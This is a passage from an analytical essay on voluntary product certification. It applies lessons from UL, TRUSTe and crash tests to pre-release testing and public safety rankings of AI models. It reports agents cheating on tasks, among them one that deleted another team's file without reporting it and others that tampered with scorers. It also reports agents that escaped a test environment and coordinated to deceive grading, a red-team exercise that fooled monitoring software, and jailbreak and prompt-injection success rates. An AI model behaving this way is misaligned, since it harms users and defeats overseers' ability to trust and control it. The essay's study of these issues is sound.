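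Competition among certifiers can also lead to full disclosure in Lizzeri's model. But Dranove and Jin warn that companies may shop around for a lenient certifier, as woodstove makers could when some of UL's rivals applied UL's standard less strictly. In their example of car emissions inspections, an inspector known for passing failing cars attracts more customers, so many local authorities send in undercover testers, much as GAO did with ENERGY STAR.

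A certifier might also take a bribe, or favour a client in exchange for other business. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models when fear of losing its reputation would keep a certifier honest. In the model, quality runs from 0 to 1, and buyers who catch the certifier lying never trust it again. If testing costs nothing and the fee for honest certification is 0.25, the half of producers with the better products pay it, so the certifier expects to earn 0.125 per period. An uncertified product sells for 0.25, but with a false top grade the maker of a poor product could sell it for 1. That maker would therefore pay a bribe of up to 0.75, which is six times what the certifier expects to earn honestly in a period.

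At a fee of 0.1, the same calculation gives an honest income of 0.08 and a bribe of up to 0.9, more than eleven periods of honest income. A certifier that charges less has less to lose by cheating. Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees and works best when one certifier does most of the business. This is hard to reconcile with Lizzeri's case for competition. A single certifier may be honest about a mark that gives buyers little information, while competing certifiers may disclose more but have less reason to protect their reputations.

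Honest certifiers may also use a simple pass mark. Pollrich and Wagner (2013) argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise results can make a certifier harder to corrupt, because they limit the bribes producers are willing to pay.

A bad certificate hurts a certifier's reputation only if buyers find out it was wrong. Strausz assumes that they learn a product's quality by using it. But someone who starts getting junk mail usually can't tell which website passed on the address, and few households know how much of their electricity bill comes from the fridge. In markets like these, a certifier's reputation can survive many bad certificates.

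### Warning signs

Buyers who can't judge the product can still look at how the certifier works. The warning signs in these cases are unverified claims, unpublished failures, standards that are too low, and a lack of checks after the award.

Reliance on unverified claims is the easiest flaw to spot, because the application form usually shows which claims a scheme accepts without checking. ENERGY STAR asked a refrigerator maker for efficiency figures but not for outside test results. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

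Failures can stay hidden even when the testing is sound. Dranove and Jin describe a scheme in which only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, chose to publish quality scores. Some of the others were assessed but told the certifier not to publish the results under their names. The insurers that published were better on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality, so a missing score didn't reliably identify a bad insurer.

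A label's rules can sometimes show that its standard is low. TRUSTe required sites to let people unsubscribe from emails, which federal law already required, and to encrypt sensitive card numbers, which the card networks required. The EPA's inspector general found in 2010 that ENERGY STAR had tried to label as many products as possible at the expense of efficiency. A high pass rate is less reliable evidence of a low standard, because companies may have studied a demanding standard before applying. About half of products passed UL's tests in its early years, while TRUSTe said it certified 88% of applicants.

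The number of certificates a scheme withdraws gives some idea of whether it checks firms after certifying them. Edelman reported that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. By his count, none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a member to change anything. TRUSTe disputed this, saying that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users.

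## Testing of AI models before release

TRUSTe's members displayed its seal on their websites, so anyone could count them. An AI company that lets outsiders test a model before release gets no seal. The public rarely sees full results and often learns only that a test took place. The developer normally decides whether to submit a model, which version to send and how early to send it.

### From pledges to agreements

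Some developers let outsiders test their models before governments had set up any testing programme. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a March 2023 evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude, which METR did in partnership with the developers. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The pledge did not specify who these experts would be or how much access they would have.

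At Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was to do much of the testing. People still dispute what the companies promised, because Sunak described an agreement but no signed contract required any of them to hand over a particular model. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given the institute their newest models before release.

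The US AI Safety Institute announced written testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Google and Microsoft had both made the 2023 pledge almost three years before CAISI announced these agreements.

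### Whether developers resisted

AI developers have not campaigned against voluntary testing as European carmakers did in 1997, but they had less need to. Euro NCAP could buy and test a Rover 100 without Rover's consent, so the carmakers had to discredit the programme or cut off its funding. An AI developer that dislikes a test can provide the model late or not at all, and outsiders may never notice. The poor access that Politico described in 2024 may have been such quiet resistance. It may also have reflected the difficulty of sharing a secret and very expensive model with a government body only a few months old.

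Developers have opposed compulsory testing more openly. In August 2024, the month it reached its agreement with the American institute, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to assess them for catastrophic risks and later to hire outside auditors. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. The industry was also unhappy when the federal government began planning to vet models in 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach and were now "reeling", and says some people wished for Biden-style regulation.

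Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls for strong regulation that applies equally to all the leading developers. Such regulation would suit a company that already spends heavily on testing, much as UL's label suited manufacturers of safe wire. The announcement also promises the government expanded early access to Anthropic's models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. But Anthropic made this offer on the day the government lifted export controls on two Anthropic products, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have volunteered without that pressure.

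### What the testers receive and look for

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to measure a model's abilities, because a refusal to help with a cyberattack reveals little about how useful the model would be to an attacker who got past its refusals. Customers get the version with safeguards, so testers also have to measure separately how hard the safeguards are to break.

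UK AISI was one of the groups that attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The main worry was a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a range of harmful tasks. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme had found none in more than 1,000 hours, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in early testing.

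METR studies whether developers could lose control of their own AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

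The evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one of which was to hack METR's own systems), and incidents that companies had reported privately. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement.

In its report, METR assessed each company without tying the work to a release, so this was not strictly pre-deployment testing. METR (2025) had already planned this shift and considers regular company reviews much more promising for this kind of risk than testing one model when it goes on sale. This makes sense because a company may use a model internally for some time before selling it, and an agent could escape control during that period.

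Testers often have little time. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that governments, private groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, but in the weeks before launch. METR's assessment window for all four companies was one month. UL's tests also took a month on average in 1916, for much simpler products. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period for CAISI's tests.

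### Who decides what gets published

CAISI's May announcement includes the number of evaluations but not the results or who may publish them. Government testing can be less secretive. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, though only after each model was on sale.

When the testers publish nothing, the public depends on the developer to report what they found. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But when it defended Fable 5 three days after launch, it repeated that no tester had found such a jailbreak and didn't mention the progress. Both statements were accurate, but someone who read only the second would have had a somewhat better impression of the safeguards.

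METR had more freedom in its 2026 pilot than under some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit its reports to the companies for approval. In the pilot, the companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to block the report. They could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without a note.

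METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This avoids the conflict of interest that LawAI sees when developers hire their own auditors, but METR still depends on the companies' goodwill, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

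The report is therefore of little use for telling the four companies apart. It does reveal a specific weakness at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent several weeks playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and METR had done nothing like it at the other three companies, so the result does not show that Anthropic's monitoring is worse than theirs. A company that allows more scrutiny than its competitors can still look worse than they do, which gives them a reason to limit scrutiny.

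### What a silent exit does to the information

Each company in METR's pilot could also leave without the public finding out. METR first wrote a private report for each participant, and the company then approved what non-public information could appear in the public report. A company could withdraw for any reason until it gave that approval, so it could read the findings about itself before deciding whether to stay.

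To see how this affects what participation means, suppose that five of ten safe companies and five of ten unsafe ones join a testing scheme. As in the earlier safety test example, safe companies do well 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%. Every company that does badly then leaves the scheme.

| What happened to the company | Safe companies | Unsafe companies | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
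| Stayed, and the report names it | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Left after a bad private report | 0.5 | 3.5 | 12.5% |
| Never joined | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Absent from the report for either reason | 5.5 | 8.5 | 39% |

If companies had to leave publicly, outsiders would know that a company that left was probably unsafe. When companies can leave silently, outsiders can't distinguish those that left from those that never joined, so they estimate a 39% chance that a company that left is safe, when the real chance is 12.5%. This helps the companies that did badly and hurts those that never joined. Health insurers that had a certifier withhold their scores benefited in the same way.

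In this example, staying is still evidence that a company is safe, because most of the unsafe companies leave. They leave only if a bad finding would be embarrassing enough. METR's report drew conclusions about the industry as a whole and let companies anonymise information, so a company with a bad private report could often stay without much embarrassment. If all ten companies stay, the report names five safe and five unsafe ones, and being named doesn't change a company's 50% chance of being safe. On these numbers, the chance that a named company is safe is therefore between 50% and 75%, probably nearer 50%.

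The example also assumes that unsafe companies are as willing to join as safe ones. Participants had to spend staff time and show outsiders their best internal models, which might have put off a company with something to hide. But the silent exit makes joining less risky for such a company. METR offered it to maintain good relationships with the companies, and perhaps fewer would have joined without it.

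METR's main conclusion is still useful to governments and to the companies themselves. Four large developers took part in the report, which found that their agents could plausibly start operating without permission, and none of them could veto it. Silent exits would matter mainly if a company with particularly bad results had left, because the finding could then be too favourable.

### The American framework of 2026

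Government interest in early access grew after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and declined to release it generally. The Next Web reports that an early draft of a presidential order would have required 90 days of testing. The White House scrapped that version in May after weeks of internal conflict.

Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It told officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to select. A developer that offered only three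 days would still be within the framework. The order also rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted outside the framework. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few partners. The government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

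Anthropic says the government imposed the controls because officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

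Outsiders cannot easily judge whether withdrawing the models was justified, because Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. By Anthropic's account, both the American government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch. Those tests did not protect the company from losing its newest products three days after release. This gives companies less reason to volunteer for testing, although a company that had refused might have been treated even more harshly.

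OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time, and the government asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for a month, and around 20 companies got access on 26 June (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

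### Whether this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. In his account, the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI then accepted a restricted launch that its chief executive called "bad news", and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad release. Conner (2026) made the same argument in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, and asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose pre-release access to American models.

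The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. That is accurate about the order's text, but Conner's account better describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have been legally free to ignore the request, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. Hoverboard makers were in a similar position with UL's standard in 2016.

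But two companies' experiences in one month don't prove that every new model now needs permission, and nobody has published evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability, a criticism that applies whether or not the order is called "licensing". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order provides a workable structure but was wrong to leave participation voluntary.

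The framework could settle some of this, but the government won't release it. Officials finalised it in early August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to Joe Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement later that month, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

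In its reply of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, on grounds that include national security and commercial confidentiality. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model.

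Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help developers prepare and might help attackers, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model. Euro NCAP's 2026 rules for crash-avoidance systems take a similar approach.

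### What participation tells an outsider now

By late 2026 most of the leading American developers had taken part in some outside testing, so participation does little to set a company apart. Absences are also hard to interpret. CAISI's May announcement doesn't name Meta, but Meta took part in METR's pilot. Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI but weren't among the four companies in METR's report. There is no full public record of who was invited, who declined and who left, so a buyer who held each absence against the company, as the suspicious buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models would, would often blame the wrong company.

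Government pressure makes participation even less informative, because a careless company has as much reason to give in as a careful one. This wouldn't matter if the results were public. Carmakers couldn't refuse NHTSA's original crash test, but buyers could still learn from it because NHTSA published the scores. American developers now face pressure to take part in government tests whose results mostly stay secret.

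Outsiders can learn slightly more from a release when the government could have stopped it. After the administration cleared GPT-5.6, they could infer that the officials who examined it saw no danger serious enough to hold it back, at least in hacking, the subject of the order's tests. This is weak reassurance, because officials also had a chance to test Fable 5 before its launch, and three days later they decided that its release was a threat to national security.

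If a developer announced that it had cancelled a release because the model did badly in the company's own safety tests, that would be stronger evidence that it cared about safety than agreeing to a test. The developer would be giving up revenue and admitting a failure, which a company that cared only about sales would be reluctant to do.

But outsiders couldn't check how strict the company's standard was or whether its earlier models had only just met it. The company might also have been giving up less than it appeared to, because it might have expected government objections that could have prevented the release anyway.

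## Public comparisons and certificates for AI systems

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it without the developer's cooperation. They can pay for access, or download the model if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. This testing by purchase makes something like star ratings possible. The closest equivalent to the UL mark is a certificate from a private company, which a maker still has to apply for.

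### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on its safety tests. It has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, though no model has results for all 17. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that developers can't train models on them.

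Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Other agents tampered with the program that scored them. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, running each variant five times. It then calculates how often the agent cheated in each scenario and averages the 25 rates.

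| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

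These scores are much more spread out than recent car ratings, but the small differences near the top mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer can be confident that Claude cheats less than Grok 4.7 on these tasks, but not that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. In 1995, GAO gave car buyers a similar reason to use star ratings only to avoid the worst cars.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. That looks fairly safe, but it could mislead a buyer who needs the model for that kind of task. Gray Swan also publishes the results for each environment, so buyers can check for this.

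### What a cheating rate depends on

Other testers have found very different rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and examined 1,518 runs one by one. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, the models cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs. Earlier audits of such tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The 0.3% figure has a different denominator, but that doesn't explain the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%.

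Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But some instructions made four of the models cheat more. A company that gives its agents strict instructions could therefore see much less cheating than the tracker shows, or in a few cases more.

Detecting cheating is also difficult. UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its comparison of models, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. It instead builds loopholes into the tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

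The tracker's ranking does not fit the best-known real case well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get the answers. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the scoring program. Four months later, OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates in the table. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in its newer models, or 25 scenarios may reveal little about what a thousand agents do together.

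### One attack or fifteen

The tracker gives no overall grade, and the ranking of models changes with the hazard. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an agent reads while working. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds against each model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest chance, at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The chance was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

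A buyer needs to notice how many attacks a figure covers. If each attack has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of 15 works is

1 − (1 − p)^15

so 94.3% over 15 attacks corresponds to about 17% for a single attack. The tracker's front page gives the single-attempt figure for chemical weapons, the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For Gemini 4 Neon this is 5.7%. On the same assumption, someone who made 15 attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The true figure would be lower if the model reliably refuses some requests however people word them, but Gray Swan did find that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

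A single grade would hide the individual scores that buyers need. Someone whose agent reads strangers' web pages should care most about prompt injection, while someone whose agent works unsupervised on the company's own files should care more about cheating. But with separate scores, buyers can ignore all but the flattering ones, which developers will advertise. A similar problem led Euro NCAP to merge its ratings in 2009.

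### Who pays the tester

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private tests to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announcement that it had raised $40 million from investors names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its products. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it also helps Google DeepMind before a release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a Gray Swan contest in October. The OpenAI Foundation lists Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, as chair of the board committee that oversees safety across OpenAI.

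The scores don't look like favours to customers. A Google model had the worst score for cheating, and Nvidia, which is working with Gray Swan on 12 more tests, made the model with the worst score for prompt injection. But an OpenAI model had the best score for cheating while Kolter held a senior position overseeing OpenAI, which gives readers less reason to trust that result.

Gray Swan's customers may get an advantage even if nobody at the company favours them. On its sales page for developers, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company offers to test an unreleased model for prompt injection and compare it with competitors' models. A customer can then fix the weaknesses before the same testers examine the released model in public. Only developers that pay can practise this way, whereas any carmaker could practise for a crash test because NHTSA's procedure was public.

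Gray Swan also sells training that makes models harder to attack. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan had modified the model. If so, the tracker now ranks some of Gray Swan's own work alongside other companies' models.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that testers who work inside AI companies should have no other significant business with those companies. Gray Swan doesn't meet this condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess. Both documents concern testers with access to a company's secrets. A conflict of interest does less damage in a public ranking because anyone can buy access to the same models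 and check the result, though they would have to write their own questions.

Few testers are wholly independent of the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the non-profit had done no paid evaluations, but unconditional donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI and Anthropic employees made up 38% of its revenue in 2025. Unlike the insurers behind American crash tests, who paid for the injuries, Gray Swan's customers and Transluce's donors don't pay when an AI agent deletes someone's files.

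### Grading chatbots and grading companies

AILuminate looks more like a star rating. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, released it in December 2024 to test how chatbots respond to thousands of prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. Each chatbot gets one of five grades, from poor to excellent. In the first version, a chatbot was "good" if it gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, and "excellent" if fewer than one in a thousand of its answers were unacceptable.

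Most of these grades depend on the reference system, so MLCommons can counter a ceiling effect by choosing a better reference system, much as Euro NCAP raises its requirements. Staff from Google, Meta and Microsoft helped to develop the benchmark, which added technical expertise but also gave companies a say in how their own products would be tested. The first version examined only what chatbots wrote, so it couldn't have detected an agent deleting another team's file.

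The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies instead of products. For its AI Safety Index, outside experts give each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control such AI.

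Such an index can cover things that no test of a released model would reveal, such as whether employees can safely report a problem. But it relies heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a company with well-written policies may score higher than one that behaves well but writes little. A company's grade also doesn't help much in choosing a model, because models from the same company can differ widely. In Gray Swan's table, Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

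### Whether developers compete on safety scores

At least one developer has advertised an outside safety score much as carmakers advertise star ratings. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it claimed that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, citing a comparison on a benchmark that Gray Swan had developed and run.

Gray Swan evidently thinks that other developers want such material. On its sales page, it advertises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that a developer publishes about a new model. But a developer that pays for a private test can normally choose which results to cite, like Milgrom's salesman, whereas it can't choose which results appear in the tracker.

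Developers have also made their models substantially harder to trick since Gray Swan's first contest in September 2024, according to Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive. He told Kahn that contestants broke some models from Chinese developers within minutes in that contest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day.

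Public embarrassment can't explain much of that improvement. In a large 2025 contest, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, but Gray Swan (2025) kept the models anonymous during the contest. Private feedback, or pressure from customers who were starting to let agents browse the web, seems a more likely cause. Failures in UL's early tests were also private, and those tests may have improved products in a similar way.

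The tracker is days old, too new to have changed any model. Kolter hopes it will lead companies to compete on safety as well as ability. He expects businesses that run a downloaded model on their own computers to want to know whether it behaves reasonably. That is a seller's view of what buyers want, much like the carmakers' surveys of the 1970s, and it doesn't show that anyone has chosen a model for its safety score.

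Competition on ability can work against safety. Coding and hacking scores measure what a model can do, and cheating can raise them. In Kouremetis's study, the average model passed 41.5% of the hacking tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A developer that trained its model to stop cheating could therefore fall behind on a capability ranking that doesn't check for it.

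### UL 3115 and AIUC-1

UL Solutions certifies products with AI in them using UL 3115, which is an outline of investigation, as the hoverboard standard was in 2016. The company's launch statement lists robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and security among the subjects it assesses.

The assessment is quite different from UL's traditional work. In an interview with Robert Slone, UL Solutions says it currently delivers its AI services "entirely through document review", without physical testing. Customers send in documents about how they built their systems. A good reviewer can notice that a company never planned for some kind of failure, but won't find a fault that the company doesn't know about or has left out of the documents. Merrill caught the false claim about asbestos paper in 1894 because he could examine the paper itself.

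UL 3115 is therefore closer to TRUSTe's self-assessments than a buyer would expect from UL's reputation. UL Solutions does emphasise monitoring and recertification, because AI systems can change after they go on sale. But TRUSTe promised annual reviews too, so a buyer would want to know how often UL carries out its own reviews.

AllMind's *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap* describes UL 3115 as a standard for physical products with AI embedded in them, and names two certified products, Qcells' Energy Management System and Omniconn Platform 4.0. A certificate for an energy-management system doesn't show whether a general-purpose model would help with a cyberattack. It also wouldn't help Mansbach's school superintendent choose between two chatbots.

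AIUC-1, a standard from Rune Kvist's start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies to AI agents, which are closer to the systems that worry people. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Unlike UL's document review, it requires technical testing, which certified companies have to repeat every few months. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was an early certificate holder.

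AIUC-1 suits companies like ElevenLabs, which sells agents to businesses that want assurance before putting them in front of customers. The certificate covers an agent as the company has set it up, including the limits on what it may do. It shouldn't reassure anyone about the underlying model, because another company could use the same model to build an agent with much weaker safeguards.

Kvist's company sells both certificates and insurance. Selling certificates gives it a reason to be lenient, as it did for TRUSTe, but selling insurance also gives it a reason to be strict if the company, or an insurer with a say in the standard, loses money when a certified agent causes damage. UL had similar incentives when manufacturers paid its fees and insurance officers ran its board.

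### Insurers that would rather not cover AI

Fire insurers supported UL because they were already paying for fires, whereas some liability insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI at all. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

An insurer that uses such a clause has little reason to pay for AI testing. Unlike car insurers, it also collects no claims to compare with test results. But exclusions can help a specialist insurer. A business that loses its cover for AI damage may look for a separate policy, and the seller can require a certificate first. The fire insurers at the Chicago fair were similarly reluctant at first, then turned to inspection.

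The role of insurers will depend on the size of the losses. Insurers can price the risk that an AI agent promises customers the wrong refund, because such mistakes are frequent and each costs fairly little. A model that helped someone make a weapon could cause losses far larger than any insurer would agree to cover, and a certificate designed for risks like refund errors might not test for that danger.

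### A certificate as a legal defence

A government can also make a certificate valuable. Participation is voluntary under Fathom's proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs), so developers need a reason to seek a certificate. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that Fathom supported but that did not pass, offered them legal protection. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would have approved the private certifiers, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence if somebody sued over an injury or property damage that its model had caused.

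The protection would have been worth most to developers that expected to be sued, so a lenient certifier would have risked the same adverse selection as TRUSTe. A strict certifier could prevent this by rejecting careless developers, but careful ones might still need another reason to apply, such as more customers or cheaper insurance.

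## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

Seven conditions best explain why some voluntary tests worked and others failed. Three concern the test itself: whether the tester can get the product without the maker's consent, whether it publishes failures by name, and whether its results predict real harm. The other four are whether the buyer bears that harm, whether someone with leverage (such as an insurer or regulator) demands a good result, whether the tester raises its standard over time, and whether anyone polices cheating. The evidence is thinnest for AI, where most of the answers are judgements.

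| Case | Needs no consent | Publishes failures | Predicts harm | Buyer bears harm | Someone with leverage | Raises the bar | Polices cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's frontal crash test | Yes | Yes | For the worst cars | Mostly | Partly | Slowly | Yes |
| Euro NCAP | Yes | Yes | Broadly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| American insurers' crash tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Little | Yes | Mostly |
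| UL mark | No | No | Little data | Mostly | Yes | Unclear | Yes, with lapses |
| E-bike batteries in New York | No | No | Unproven | Shared with neighbours | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| ENERGY STAR before 2011 | Yes, but little outside testing | Rarely | Unchecked | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Barely |
| TRUSTe's privacy seal | Yes, but few checks | No | No | Yes | No | No sign of it | Barely |
| AI tests before release | No | Rarely | Partly | Often not | In America, since June 2026 | Unknown | Partly |
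| Gray Swan's tracker | Yes | Yes | Unproven | Often not | Not yet | Too new | Partly |
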